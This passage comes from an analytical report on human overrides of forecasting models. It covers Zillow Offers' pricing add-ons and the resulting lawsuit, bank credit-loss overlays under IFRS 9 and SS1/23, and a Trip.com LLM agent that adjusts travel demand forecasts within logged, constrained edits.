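In this example, Zillow expects to resell a home for $400,000. It allows $8,000 for repairs, $20,000 for selling costs and $18,000 for holding the home for 80 days. The holding cost of $225 a day comes from an employee who spoke to Business Insider, and the other amounts are invented. After deducting its fee and the cost of repairs, Zillow pays the owner $350,000, which leaves a profit of $4,000, or 1% of the resale price.

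| What happens | Zillow pays | Other costs | Resale price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | $350,000 | $46,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| The home sells for 5% less | $350,000 | $46,000 | $380,000 | −$16,000 |
| Zillow adds 7% to its offer | $374,500 | $46,000 | $400,000 | −$20,500 |
| Zillow adds 7% and the home sells for 5% less | $374,500 | $46,000 | $380,000 | −$40,500 |
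| Zillow adds 7% and the home sells for $24,500 more | $374,500 | $46,000 | $424,500 | $4,000 |

A forecast that is 5% too high turns a small profit into a loss four times as large. Holding a home for another 40 days would cost $9,000.

In the last row, the extra 7% does no harm because the model had underestimated the resale price by the same amount. Raising an offer can be a sensible correction to a forecast that is too low, or a decision to overpay. Zillow seems to have raised its offers for both reasons.

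### Too much profit and too few homes

Early in 2021, Zillow's forecasts were too low. Home prices were rising quickly, and the company's first-quarter return was 5.49% per home before interest, above the 2% limit. But it bought only 1,856 homes. The chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors that this was "not quite at the pace we planned" and that Zillow was still refining its models to catch up with prices.

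Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that the complaint quotes at length, reported that the head of Zillow Offers called the situation "code red" at a meeting that spring because the company was going to miss its annual target for purchases and was falling behind Opendoor, its largest competitor. Zillow responded with a plan to buy homes faster, which employees knew as Project Ketchup because the company had to catch up.

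Zillow was also automating more of its pricing. In February 2021, it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer on some homes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a federal district court order based on the investors' allegations, describes this as removing the pricing expert from the process. In June, Zillow announced a new version of the Zestimate that it said would react faster to the market.

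### Add-ons that analysts could not remove

Managers then raised the offers further. Parker and Putzier reported that Zillow had changed its software to add automatically to the prices analysts suggested, and that one of these additions, the "gross pricing overlay", could be as much as 7%. Their sources said the system routinely overrode the analysts' prices. Bloomberg also reported that Zillow sometimes raised the software's figure by tens of thousands of dollars.

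One witness in the complaint, who worked on the team that tracked Zillow's purchases against its goals, said that Zillow did not change its algorithms but added the overlay to the price they calculated. The witness estimated that the first overlay raised offers by about 4% on average around the start of June, and that the total increase reached 7% to 8% by July.

The other witness was an analyst who priced homes. From about March 2021, the analyst's spreadsheet added an amount from the Offer Calibration System. The analyst could change other values in the spreadsheet but not that one. The system added $75,000 to one home the analyst had priced at $800,000. The analyst said about 10% of offers had such an add-on at first, and 90% by September.

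Zillow judged the analyst partly on the accuracy of these valuations, and the analyst complained that the add-ons were distorting them. Managers also asked the analyst to review homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days. The analyst always concluded that the home would have sold at the original price, but had an incentive to defend their own valuations.

Analysts could still object, but the people they told apparently would not act. According to the complaint, analysts told the machine-learning team that the add-ons were too high, and the team insisted the system was working properly. The first witness asked a superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying. The superior replied that someone else was making the decisions and that Zillow was willing to take more risk.

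Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. A California employee told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said (Inman, 2021). An unexpectedly high acceptance rate is an early sign that a company's offers are too generous, and the company can see it before the homes are resold.

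Meanwhile, Zillow was cutting contractors' pay, according to Business Insider's sources. Some contractors stopped taking its jobs, and homes went longer without repairs.

### The closure

Zillow paused new purchases in October 2021 and announced on 2 November that it would close Zillow Offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter, less than a third of the number it bought. The company planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

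Zillow wrote down the value of the homes it had bought in the third quarter by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it would buy in the fourth, according to Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm. The upper estimate brings the total to $569 million, the figure Bloomberg Businessweek reported.

In the announcement from Zillow Group (2021), Barton's explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He also said that Zillow had bought homes at higher prices "unintentionally". One of the complaint's witnesses, who worked in the south-east, recalled regional managers saying that Zillow was overpaying intentionally, on orders from its leaders. Both accounts could be partly true, since executives may have meant to pay more than the model suggested without expecting to lose so much.

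CFO Allen Parker came closer to the insiders' account on that day's call with analysts, saying that Zillow had decided it "needed to increase our acquisition pace" (The Real Deal, 2021).

### What the courts decided

The investors accused Zillow of misleading them between August and November 2021 about the business. In August, for example, Zillow credited its faster buying partly to better pricing models, without mentioning Project Ketchup. It did say it was "testing price elasticity", and argued in court that this and similar remarks told investors enough.

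The District Court let most of the case proceed in December 2022, but at that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. Zillow argued that using the add-ons was no different from adjusting its models. The judge did not accept this, because it contradicted the complaint's claim that people had decided on the add-ons while the models were automatic.

In August 2024, the same court allowed the investors to sue as a group. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), again without ruling on whether Zillow had misled anyone. On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a trial was due in September 2027.

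Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reported on 28 October that Zillow had agreed to settle for that amount in cash rather than go to trial, with insurance covering about $48 million. Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval. If it goes through, no jury will hear the evidence about the add-ons. Even a trial would have dealt mainly with what Zillow told investors, and only indirectly with why it lost money.

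### Which explanation fits best

The model had failed to keep up with rising prices, and Zillow later said that its errors were far more volatile than expected. But low estimates don't explain why Zillow overpaid. If the complaint's witness is right that Zillow didn't change its algorithms, the add-ons explain much of the switch from pricing homes too low to overpaying for them.

The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. Homes that Zillow sold in the first quarter brought in about $358,000 each, so the loss was roughly 9% of a typical price, or a little less if the later homes were more expensive. By this rough calculation, without add-ons of 7% to 8%, the loss might have been 1% or 2%, within the range that Zillow had said it could accept.

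The add-ons explain only part of the loss. If Zillow had kept earning the first quarter's 5.5% before interest, add-ons of that size would have left it with a loss of only 1.5% to 2.5%. Something else must have made the homes worth less than Zillow had hoped, such as slower price growth, skimpier repairs or the pressure to sell thousands of homes quickly. So an unpredictable market is a reasonable part of the explanation. But Zillow had used up its margin for error before the forecasts went wrong, and it was buying five times as many homes as in the first quarter. At the first quarter's pace, a loss of $31,000 per home would have totaled about $58 million.

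This calculation relies on one anonymous witness for the average add-on, and it compares homes from different quarters. A Bank of America study of more than 300 Zillow-owned homes, described in Fortune (2021), also suggests that Zillow overpaid. The prices Zillow paid in Austin implied growth of 27% a year since each home's last sale, compared with 6% a year for the local market over five years. This comparison exaggerates the problem if many of the homes had last sold recently, when prices were rising fastest.

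Weaker human checks probably let the problem grow, but they are less convincing as its original cause. Employees had noticed the overpaying and complained. If executives had decided to take more risk, the analysts needed the power to block an offer, or a way to reach someone who had that power. Orchard, another home-pricing company, used its automated system for about 70% of the process and had people step in when there were too few comparable sales. That would help price an unusual house, but it wouldn't stop managers who wanted to pay more for every house.

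The best-supported explanation is that Zillow raised its offers to win more homes, gave its analysts no way to stop the increases, and was then badly exposed to losses when homes resold for less than expected. Barton's explanation is true but omits Zillow's decision to pay more than its models and analysts recommended.

### Growth as a separate line

Zillow's argument that an add-on is no different from a change to the model is correct for the homeowner, who receives $374,500 either way, but not for anyone checking the forecast afterwards. Suppose Zillow builds the $24,500 into the model's resale forecast, which becomes $424,500, and the home sells for $400,000. The model appears to have missed by 6%, although the extra $24,500 came from a target rather than a prediction. If Zillow records the add-on separately, a reviewer can see that the forecast was exactly right and that the company chose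 to overpay.

The add-on had its own place in the analyst's spreadsheet, and many employees knew about it, but they seem not to have agreed on its purpose. The analyst believed that it reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, while others understood that Zillow was paying extra to gain market share. Zillow could test a forecast against resale prices, but paying extra for growth required a judgment about how much growth was worth, which the machine-learning team had no special authority to make.

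Zillow could have entered the two parts separately, as in this invented breakdown of the $24,500.

| Line | Amount | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for rising prices | $14,000 | Compare with resale prices, and reduce it when the model catches up |
| Extra payment to win more homes | $10,500 | Set a budget, an owner and an end date |

The first line would also have guarded against double counting, which became a risk in June, when Zillow launched its faster-reacting Zestimate while the add-ons were still growing.

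The second line would have shown executives that, at $10,500 a home, they were spending about $102 million extra on the 9,680 homes bought in the third quarter. The planned profit on those homes, at $4,000 each, was $39 million. An executive might still have approved the spending to catch up with Opendoor, but would have had to defend the amount. With an end date, someone would also have had to renew the decision. The witness who tracked Zillow's goals said the company knew by about August that it would reach its target for purchases, but the witness did not think it had removed the overlay by then.

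Putting an add-on on a separate line helps only if someone outside the team that wants growth can challenge it, as rules for banks require. At Zillow, the people best placed to see that an offer was too high could change almost everything in the spreadsheet except the add-on.

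## Banks that adjust their credit-loss models

Some of Zillow's analysts noticed that its offers were too high, but they had no way to lower them. To prevent this at banks, supervisors want someone with enough authority to object to check both a model and any changes people make to its output. That person should not have built the model or gain anything from its approval. Banks use such models to forecast their losses from unpaid loans. Managers then adjust the forecasts with overrides, which banks call overlays.

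Supervisors care about these forecasts because they affect how safe a bank looks. A bank must immediately deduct expected loan losses from its profit, as a provision. This reduces its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If the loss forecast is too low, the bank reports more capital than it really has.

### Expected credit loss

Most large banks outside the United States follow IFRS 9, an international accounting standard. The usual way to calculate a provision under it is

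$$\text{expected credit loss} = \text{PD} \times \text{LGD} \times \text{EAD}$$

PD, the probability of default, is the chance that a borrower stops paying. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank doesn't recover through steps such as selling the borrower's building. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes at default. Banks repeat the calculation for several economic scenarios, weight the results by each scenario's probability and discount later losses, but the examples below omit these steps.

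Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 million to owners of shops and offices (the figures in these examples are invented, and amounts are in millions). Its model estimates a 2% probability of default over the next 12 months and a 40% loss given default. The expected credit loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 8.0.

How far ahead the bank has to forecast defaults depends on the loan's stage. For a loan in Stage 1, which covers most healthy loans, the bank provides for defaults in the next 12 months. If the credit risk has increased significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank provides for defaults over the loan's remaining life. Stage 3 is for loans that have already gone bad.

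### An overlay for higher interest rates

The bank's model is based on data from ten years of low interest rates. Rates have now risen sharply, and borrowers who owe 300 of the 1,000 have variable-rate loans. The data include no borrowers like these with such high payments, so the model still estimates their chance of default at 2%.

The bank's analysts can recalculate each borrower's accounts with the higher interest costs to see who could no longer pay. They can also estimate what the buildings would sell for if property prices fell. *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), a European Central Bank review of how banks provide for risks missing from their historical data, recommends both kinds of simulation. Suppose the analysts raise the probability of default on these loans to 5% and the loss given default to 50%.

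$$\text{model's figure for the 300: } 0.02 \times 0.40 \times 300 = 2.4$$

$$\text{with the higher estimates: } 0.05 \times 0.50 \times 300 = 7.5$$

The overlay is the difference, 5.1, and it raises the total provision from 8.0 to 13.1.

If one team had made an overlay for defaults alone, it would have added 3.6, and a second team looking only at property prices would have added 0.6. The total of 4.2 is 0.9 too low because it leaves out the higher loss on each of the additional defaults. This is one reason to adjust the parts of the formula instead of adding a lump sum at the end.

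The bank also has to decide whether any of these loans belong in Stage 2. Say it concludes that the risk has increased significantly for 100 of the 300, and that those borrowers have a 15% chance of defaulting before their loans end. The expected loss on the 100 is then 0.15 × 0.50 × 100 = 7.5, three times the 12-month figure. The overlay grows from 5.1 to 10.1 and the provision to 18.1. If a bank adds an overlay for higher risk but leaves every loan in Stage 1, it provides only for defaults expected in the next 12 months.

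### Two figures in the accounts

A bank can show its readers how much of the provision came from the model and how much from people. For the example, the disclosure might look like this:

| Loans | Amount | Model's figure | Overlay | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, Stage 1 | 700 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Variable rate, Stage 1 | 200 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Variable rate, Stage 2 | 100 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
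| **Total** | **1,000** | **8.0** | **10.1** | **18.1** |

More than half of this provision is an overlay, but a reader who saw only the 18.1 would not know this. Barclays warns in its 2025 results that its impairment calculations (impairment is the accounting term for credit losses) rely on models "subject to ongoing adjustment and modifications". Investors can't learn the size of the adjustments from a warning like that, but they can from the table, which also shows where to direct questions.

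Separate figures also help when the bank retrains the model. Suppose adding data from the period of high rates raises the model's figure from 8.0 to 14.0. If the bank's view of the total hasn't changed, the overlay should fall to 4.1. If nobody cuts it, the provision becomes 24.1 and the bank counts 6.0 of the interest-rate risk twice.

### Why not put the risk into the model?

The ECB prefers overlays with a sound method behind them when data on a new risk are scarce. In its view, forcing the risk into a statistical model without enough data makes the model worse, and ignoring the risk leads a bank to underestimate its losses. Some banks use another approach, the in-model adjustment, in which people change the model's inputs or settings before or while it runs. This resembles letting spare-parts buyers change a demand forecast while the algorithm still decides on the stock.

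Other banks argue that their models already cover new risks because they include forecasts of national income (GDP). If a war or a trade dispute harms the economy, GDP falls and the models predict more defaults. ECB supervisors objected in 2023 that banks had designed these models before 2018 and that the models can't predict which industries a new risk will hit.

A credit-loss model that uses only total sales can underestimate a bank's losses when some borrowers do badly and others do well, because the firms that do badly add more to losses than the others take away. For example, suppose a bank has lent 500 to exporters and 500 to firms that sell at home. In a trade war, the exporters' sales fall by 20% and the other firms' sales rise by 20%, so total sales don't change and the model keeps the probability of default at 2%. But if the exporters' probability rises to 8% and the other firms'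 falls only to 1%, the average is 4.5%. With a loss given default of 40%, the expected loss is then 18 instead of 8.

### What an overlay needs under SS1/23

Britain has the most detailed rules for overlays. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 applies to banks and building societies that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models, and it also covers the models behind their financial reports. In April 2026 the regulator extended it to the models these banks use in stress tests, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, written for the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

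The table applies the 2023 text to the interest-rate overlay.

| What the bank has to set out | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Reason | The model's data contain no period of high interest rates |
| Calculation | Simulated defaults and property values for each variable-rate borrower |
| Approval | The risk committee, because the overlay is large |
| Independent review | Someone outside the team checks the data, the reasoning and the result, and asks why the model fell short |
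| Reduction or removal | Cut the overlay as the retrained model takes in the effect of higher rates |
| Prolonged use | If the overlay is still there after a year, validate the model again and repair it |

These entries serve much the same purpose as those on an initiative line, but a bank must also state at the start what would make it reduce or remove the overlay, which is a practice companies could copy. SS1/23 doesn't require a fixed end date, which seems right because the risk may outlast any date the bank picks. However, a vague condition, such as "when uncertainty subsides", can leave an overlay in place for years. The trigger for prolonged use limits this by requiring a bank that keeps making the same overlay for the same fault to consider whether the model itself is wrong.

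SS1/23 also tells banks to show model results with and without overlays when reporting them for decisions. Executives therefore see both forecasts, unlike under Microsoft's old process for combining country forecasts.

After consulting banks on a draft, the Prudential Regulation Authority changed the wording to recognise adjustments as "an important risk management tool", according to *PS6/23*. It also asked for closer review of large overlays than of small ones.

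*Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025), a letter from the regulator to banks' chief financial officers, reports that the major British banks' auditors expected them to need several more years to comply fully with SS1/23. Banks had made some progress with their models of loans to individuals, but generally less with their models of loans to companies. Overlays for borrowers struggling with higher payments had mostly shrunk, in some cases because the effects had already reached most of the borrowers.

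In the letter, Bailey also asks banks to monitor their forecasts before and after overlays, for different groups of borrowers and for each part of the formula. A bank that did this for long enough would have the records to calculate the forecast value added by its overlays.

### What the European Central Bank found

The ECB asked 51 banks in November 2022 how they provided for new risks, told each one what to improve, and repeated the exercise with figures for the end of 2023. The risks included energy supply, supply chains, inflation, geopolitics, the environment and high interest rates. The ECB added two banks the second time but left them out of its comparisons.

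Overlays made up about a quarter of provisions on performing loans (Stages 1 and 2). New risks kept arriving, so the share wasn't falling, though people often expected overlays to shrink as new data came in. Depending on the risk, 53% to 76% of the banks covered it with overlays, while 2% to 10% relied only on in-model adjustments.

The banks had improved between the two reviews, although more in recognising risks than in following through on them.

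| Share of banks | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Provided for climate and environmental risks | 16% | 55% |
| Let overlays or in-model adjustments affect a loan's stage, at least partly | 43% | 49% |
| Moved groups of loans to Stage 2 together when a risk affected them all | 29% | 38% |

About half of the banks still provided for a higher risk without letting it affect the stage, as in the earlier example. The ECB says this contradicts the accounting standard. Other common faults were "umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks with one amount, and overlays on the total loss with no explanation of which part of the formula had changed. A third of the banks relied too heavily on purely subjective judgment.

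An umbrella overlay, like a business unit's single figure of 103.5 million, is hard to challenge because it isn't broken down by cause. If a bank adds 20 for "economic uncertainty", nobody can say which event would justify reducing it by 5.

At 44% of the banks, the review also found no clear description of who did what in making overlays, and finance and the business units had little or no part in the process. The risk department took the lead, with few checks on its work. In the corporate cases, finance worried that the business units had too much influence over the forecast, but at these banks they may have too little, since the staff who deal with borrowers are often the first to hear that one of them is in trouble. The ECB wants finance more involved because accountants have long experience with risks that nobody can model statistically.

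The review also found that banks with weak practices had lower provisions on average, and argued that more information about risks tends to raise provisions. That is probably true for a bank that has been ignoring a rare but serious risk, but not in general. If a provision is already a fair estimate, new information should lower it about as much as it raises it over time. The lower provisions are a warning sign, but the review would need to compare them with later losses to show that they were too low.

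### American guidance and the EU's AI Act

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the standard American guidance on model risk for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Guynn, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision and regulation, listed it among the superseded documents. The OCC was one of the other two regulators, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the same guidance for the national banks that the agency supervises.

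The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas but makes clear that they are advice. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

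The guidance gives overlays much less space than SS1/23 does. It mentions them as one response when a model no longer performs as expected, and suggests that banks compare a bought-in model's output with actual results to support any overlay. It does not list reasons for overlays, approvals or conditions for removing them. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model, so an overlay calculated by multiplying three numbers would not normally count as a model, though the larger model it changes would.

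The ECB can go further and require a bank to follow a particular provisioning policy if it thinks the bank's provisions don't cover its risks, although it doesn't set accounting rules.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also deals with human overrides. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what a system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions. The Act treats most AI that judges the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not AI that a company uses to forecast its own revenue. As passed in 2024, it would have applied Article 14 to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this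 to December 2027 at the latest, so the starting date depends on what became of that proposal.

### How a validator checks a model

Model validation is more formal and independent than the checks at Microsoft's finance department. A validator following SS1/23 and the American guidance might work through the property-loan model as follows.

The validator first checks whether the model's design suits its purpose and whether its assumptions are reasonable. One test is to change an input and check how the forecast responds. If interest rates rise from 1% to 5% and the probability of default stays at 2%, the model either has no input for interest rates or gives that input no weight. The validator can also build a simple model for comparison. If it forecasts a loss of 12 and the bank's model forecasts 8, somebody has to explain the difference.

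The validator next checks whether the loans in the historical data resemble the loans the bank has now. A model trained on loans to small shops may do badly on loans for office towers, and data from ten calm years contain few of the defaults the bank most needs to understand. The validator also reviews any changes people made to the data to fill such gaps, and checks that the code does what the documents describe.

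Then the validator compares the forecasts with what happened. Suppose the 1,000 consists of 1,000 loans of one million each, and the model gives each a 2% chance of default. It therefore forecasts 20 defaults. If the loans defaulted independently of each other, the typical spread around that number would be

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$$

and the result should fall between about 11 and 29 in 95% of years. With 35 defaults, the model looks wrong. But property owners tend to get into trouble at the same time, so the true range is wider, and 35 defaults in a recession may not be enough to reject the model. A validator needs several years, including a bad one, to be confident either way.

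It also helps to check each part of the formula separately, because errors in the parts can cancel out. If 4% of the loans default instead of the forecast 2%, but the bank loses 20% on each instead of 40%, the total loss is 0.8% of the loans, exactly as forecast. If property prices then fall and the loss on each default rises to 40%, the total loss doubles to 1.6%.

After approval, someone has to keep checking the model against limits the bank set in advance. Bailey's letter recommends operating boundaries, the range of economic conditions in which the bank expects the model to work. If the model was built on data with interest rates between 0% and 2%, a rate of 5% is outside its boundary, so the bank knows before any borrower has defaulted that it may need an overlay. A backtest can't give a warning this early. Some British banks had no such boundaries and no plans to introduce them.

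Validators need to be independent. SS1/23 says they should not help develop the model or have a stake in its approval, and expects banks to give them separate reporting lines. The new American guidance is looser, and says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, regardless of how the bank is organised. That is true, but outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than rigour.

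Independent reviewers achieve little if banks can ignore them. American regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with expertise, independence and enough influence to get things changed. Under SS1/23, validators should be able to take concerns to the board, and banks should consider limiting or forbidding the use of a model with serious faults.

All this is easiest to apply to models. An overlay based on expert judgment may have no code to inspect or history to test. Bailey reports that some British banks were still working out what skills their staff would need to check such overlays independently.

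### Testing an overlay against losses

The ECB's review examined how banks made their overlays but didn't compare the overlays with later losses, so it can't show whether the overlays made the forecasts more accurate.

For a simple overlay, the calculation is the same as for a demand forecast. In the first version of the example, the model forecasts a loss of 8.0 over 12 months and the overlay raises it to 13.1. If defaults in that year cost the bank 12.0, the error falls from 4.0 to 1.1, and the forecast value added is +2.9. If they cost 9.0, the error grows from 1.0 to 4.1, and the value added is −3.1. Provisions for Stage 2 loans take longer to test because the losses may arrive over many years. The bank may also respond to the overlay by giving weak borrowers more time to pay. If this prevents defaults, a justified overlay would look too high.

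Overlays for rare events are harder still to evaluate, and the usual measure of error can give the wrong answer. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and would cost the bank 50. The expected loss is 5.0, so a bank whose model ignores the event should add 5.0. The table shows how that overlay would score on average.

| | No overlay | Overlay of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error if nothing happens (90%) | 0 | 5 |
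| Error if the event happens (10%) | 50 | 45 |
| **Average error** | **5.0** | **9.0** |
| **Average squared error** | **250** | **225** |

The correct overlay makes the forecast score much worse on average error, because average error is lowest when the forecast matches the most typical outcome, which is no loss at all. The accounting standard requires the expected loss instead. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives more weight to large misses, and the forecast then scores better with the overlay than without it. A bank that copied forecast value added from demand planning without this change would teach its staff to ignore rare disasters.

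Even with the right measure, the overlay would look wasteful in nine years out of ten. A single bank can't wait decades to learn whether an overlay was justified, so it would have to assess many overlays for different risks together, or combine its records with those of other banks.

### Overlays that follow profits

There is more evidence on whether banks use overlays to smooth their profits. Overlays are well suited to this because raising one lowers profit that year, and cutting it later raises profit in the year of the cut.

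| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before provisions | 120 | 80 |
| Charge from the model | −20 | −20 |
| Profit without an overlay | 100 | 60 |
| Effect of the overlay | −20 | +20 |
| **Reported profit** | **80** | **80** |

The bank earns 160 over the two years either way, but investors see a steady business instead of a fall of 40%.

The ECB examined whether banks use overlays to steer reported profit by comparing 51 banks at the end of 2023. It compared each bank's profit before provisions with its provisions from overlays and from models, all as a percentage of performing loans. Banks with higher profits had larger overlays, and the relationship was statistically significant. Provisions from models showed no correlation with profit. The ECB concludes that overlays are "also a potential tool for earnings management".

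This is the best evidence available on the question, and it fits the smoothing motive. But it compares different banks at one moment, whereas smoothing happens within one bank from year to year. Riskier lending is another possible explanation. Banks that lend to riskier customers charge higher interest, so they may earn more before provisions and also have more need for overlays to cover new risks. The models' figures should reflect ordinary risk too, and they don't follow profit. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the overlays cover the risks that the models miss. A stronger test would follow the same banks through good and bad years and allow for the kinds of loans they make.

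Banks may also consider their competitors when they make adjustments. *Asset quality risks contained*, an article in the Luxembourg business magazine Delano, reports that overlays supply from 0% to 70% of a bank's coverage, and that managers at some French banks use them to avoid being too far from their competitors. If several banks do this, their provisions will be similar, but investors will learn little about the risk from them, just as a central forecast that borrows from the business units can no longer serve as a check on those units.

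Old overlays give managers the most room to manage earnings. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), by d-fine, a consulting firm that advises banks on the alternatives, reports that some euro-area banks still had broad adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, which it says leaves substantial scope for this. Deloitte's *IFRS 9* update on banks' results for the end of 2025 describes overlays as a small share of expected losses, up slightly in the last quarter. The ECB's one-quarter share isn't directly comparable with Deloitte's small share, because the ECB counted only provisions on performing loans.

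The records that SS1/23 requires would help to distinguish smoothing from honest caution. Suppose the bank in the example wrote down that it would cut its interest-rate overlay once the retrained model covered high rates. Cutting the overlay in the quarter when the new model starts would follow that plan. But if the bank cuts it two quarters earlier, while the old model is still running and profit is about to miss its target, a reviewer has reason to ask whether the cut was made to raise profit.

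## Trip.com's AI agent that makes the adjustments

Researchers at Trip.com, a Chinese online travel company, built a system in which a language model makes the overrides, so software produces both the baseline and the final forecast. At a bank, people make the overlays and other people check them. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between a plausible forecast and one a business can use the "last mile". Trip.com's agent edits a finished forecast, as a demand planner would, whereas Microsoft's Finn agent chooses and runs forecasting models.

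The baseline comes from TimesFM, a Google model that was trained on many kinds of data and can forecast a new series without further training. In this system it uses only past sales, so it has no holiday calendar or news. The agent looks up holidays, sales from the same season in earlier years, event descriptions and user feedback, and uses them to adjust the forecast.

### A baseline that nobody can overwrite

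The agent works on a table with four columns: the date, actual sales, the baseline and the final forecast. The final forecast column starts as a copy of the baseline, and the agent can edit only that column. This preserves the original forecast, which Microsoft's old country process did not do.

The agent can change the forecast only through specific kinds of edits. It can multiply, add to or cap the values in a range of dates, replace the values on particular dates, or apply a list of such edits. The software checks that each edit falls within the forecast period, and it may reject one that repeats or contradicts another.

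A log records each edit's event, dates, reason, evidence and confidence score. The agent also has instructions to skip an edit if the baseline already reflects the event, which guards against double counting.

When a long forecast contains several events, the agent passes each event to a separate reasoning step that can read the table but not change it. Each step proposes edits, which go through the same checks.

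### One revision, step by step

In one test, the agent forecast daily ticket sales on a popular domestic air route in China from 31 December 2025. (The researchers rescaled the sales figures to hide the real ones, which doesn't affect percentage errors.) It revised the forecast for New Year like this:

1. The holiday calendar listed 1 and 2 January 2026 as holidays.
2. The sales history showed 807.6 on 1 January 2025, a holiday, and 1,336.5 on the next day, a normal workday. The ratio is about 0.60.
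3. The baseline for the two days in 2026 was close to the normal level, so it did not already include a holiday dip.
4. The agent multiplied both baseline values by 0.60 and logged the edit with a confidence of 0.7.

| Date | Actual | Baseline | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 807.6 | | |
| 2 January 2025 | 1,336.5 | | |
| 1 January 2026 | | 1,012.5 | 607.5 |
| 2 January 2026 | | 1,057.0 | 634.2 |

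The edited forecast had a MAPE of 4.65% over the three-day holiday, compared with 51.5% for TimesFM. But the 0.60 ratio comes from one holiday and one ordinary day, and it would have been too low if 2 January 2025 had been unusually busy. The log contains both figures, so a reviewer can spot this weakness.

Under the instructions for the separate reasoning steps, an edit gets a confidence score of 0.7 if it has one strong piece of evidence and 0.9 if it has two that agree. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of such edits improve the forecast. Only a record of past edits could show how many do.

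### The Spring Festival

Another test started on 1 February 2026 and covered 23 days, including the Spring Festival holiday from 15 to 23 February. TimesFM forecast sales of 842 to 1,449 a day, roughly continuing the level from before the holiday. During the same holiday in 2025, sales were only about 347 to 523 a day. The agent replaced TimesFM's holiday forecasts with the 2025 values, day by day, and did the same for the six days before the holiday.

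The researchers also ran Prophet, a widely used statistical forecasting tool, with holiday information.

| Forecast | MAPE, holiday | MAPE, all 23 days | Average error, holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip.com's agent | 32.84% | 22.33% | 102 |
| Prophet | 155.95% | 82.66% | 507 |
| TimesFM (the baseline) | 262.76% | 131.06% | 857 |

The forecast value added is about 230 percentage points, measured against a baseline that was several times too high. The adjustment is also a large downward override, the kind that worked best for human planners.

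However, a spreadsheet formula that copied last year's sales, matched to the lunar calendar, would have produced nearly the same forecast. The result mostly shows the value of looking at last year's holiday, which anyone planning for this route would presumably do. Liao and colleagues don't compare the agent with such a formula or with a human planner. The agent did decide on its own to look at last year, which could save a lot of work across many routes, but they don't measure the saving.

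The published errors imply that sales averaged roughly 320 a day during the holiday, compared with 441 the year before, so the agent's forecast, which copied the previous year, was still about a third too high.

### Four holidays in 126 days

The forecast from 31 December ran until 5 May 2026 and included four holidays. The table shows the average error in each period. The figures for ordinary days are not in the paper but can be calculated from the others.

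| Period | Days | Agent | Prophet | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 3 | 28 | 241 | 304 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 89 | 509 | 743 |
| Qingming Festival | 3 | 169 | 199 | 324 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 59 | 188 | 516 |
| Ordinary days | 106 | 205 | 153 | 204 |
| **All days** | **126** | **186** | **183** | **260** |

The agent had the smallest error on every holiday, but over the whole period it did slightly worse than Prophet. On ordinary days it was about as accurate as TimesFM, but its error was a third larger than Prophet's, which cancelled its holiday gains over Prophet. Trip.com could probably have improved the forecast more with a better baseline than with a better agent.

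The agent looks better on MAPE, at 18.9% for the full period compared with 27.3% for Prophet and 38.1% for TimesFM. Sales on this route are low during holidays, so MAPE gives errors on those days more weight. Someone planning total capacity for the four months would care more about the average error.

The gain was smallest at Qingming, probably because the agent edited only the last of the three days.

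### A memory of past errors

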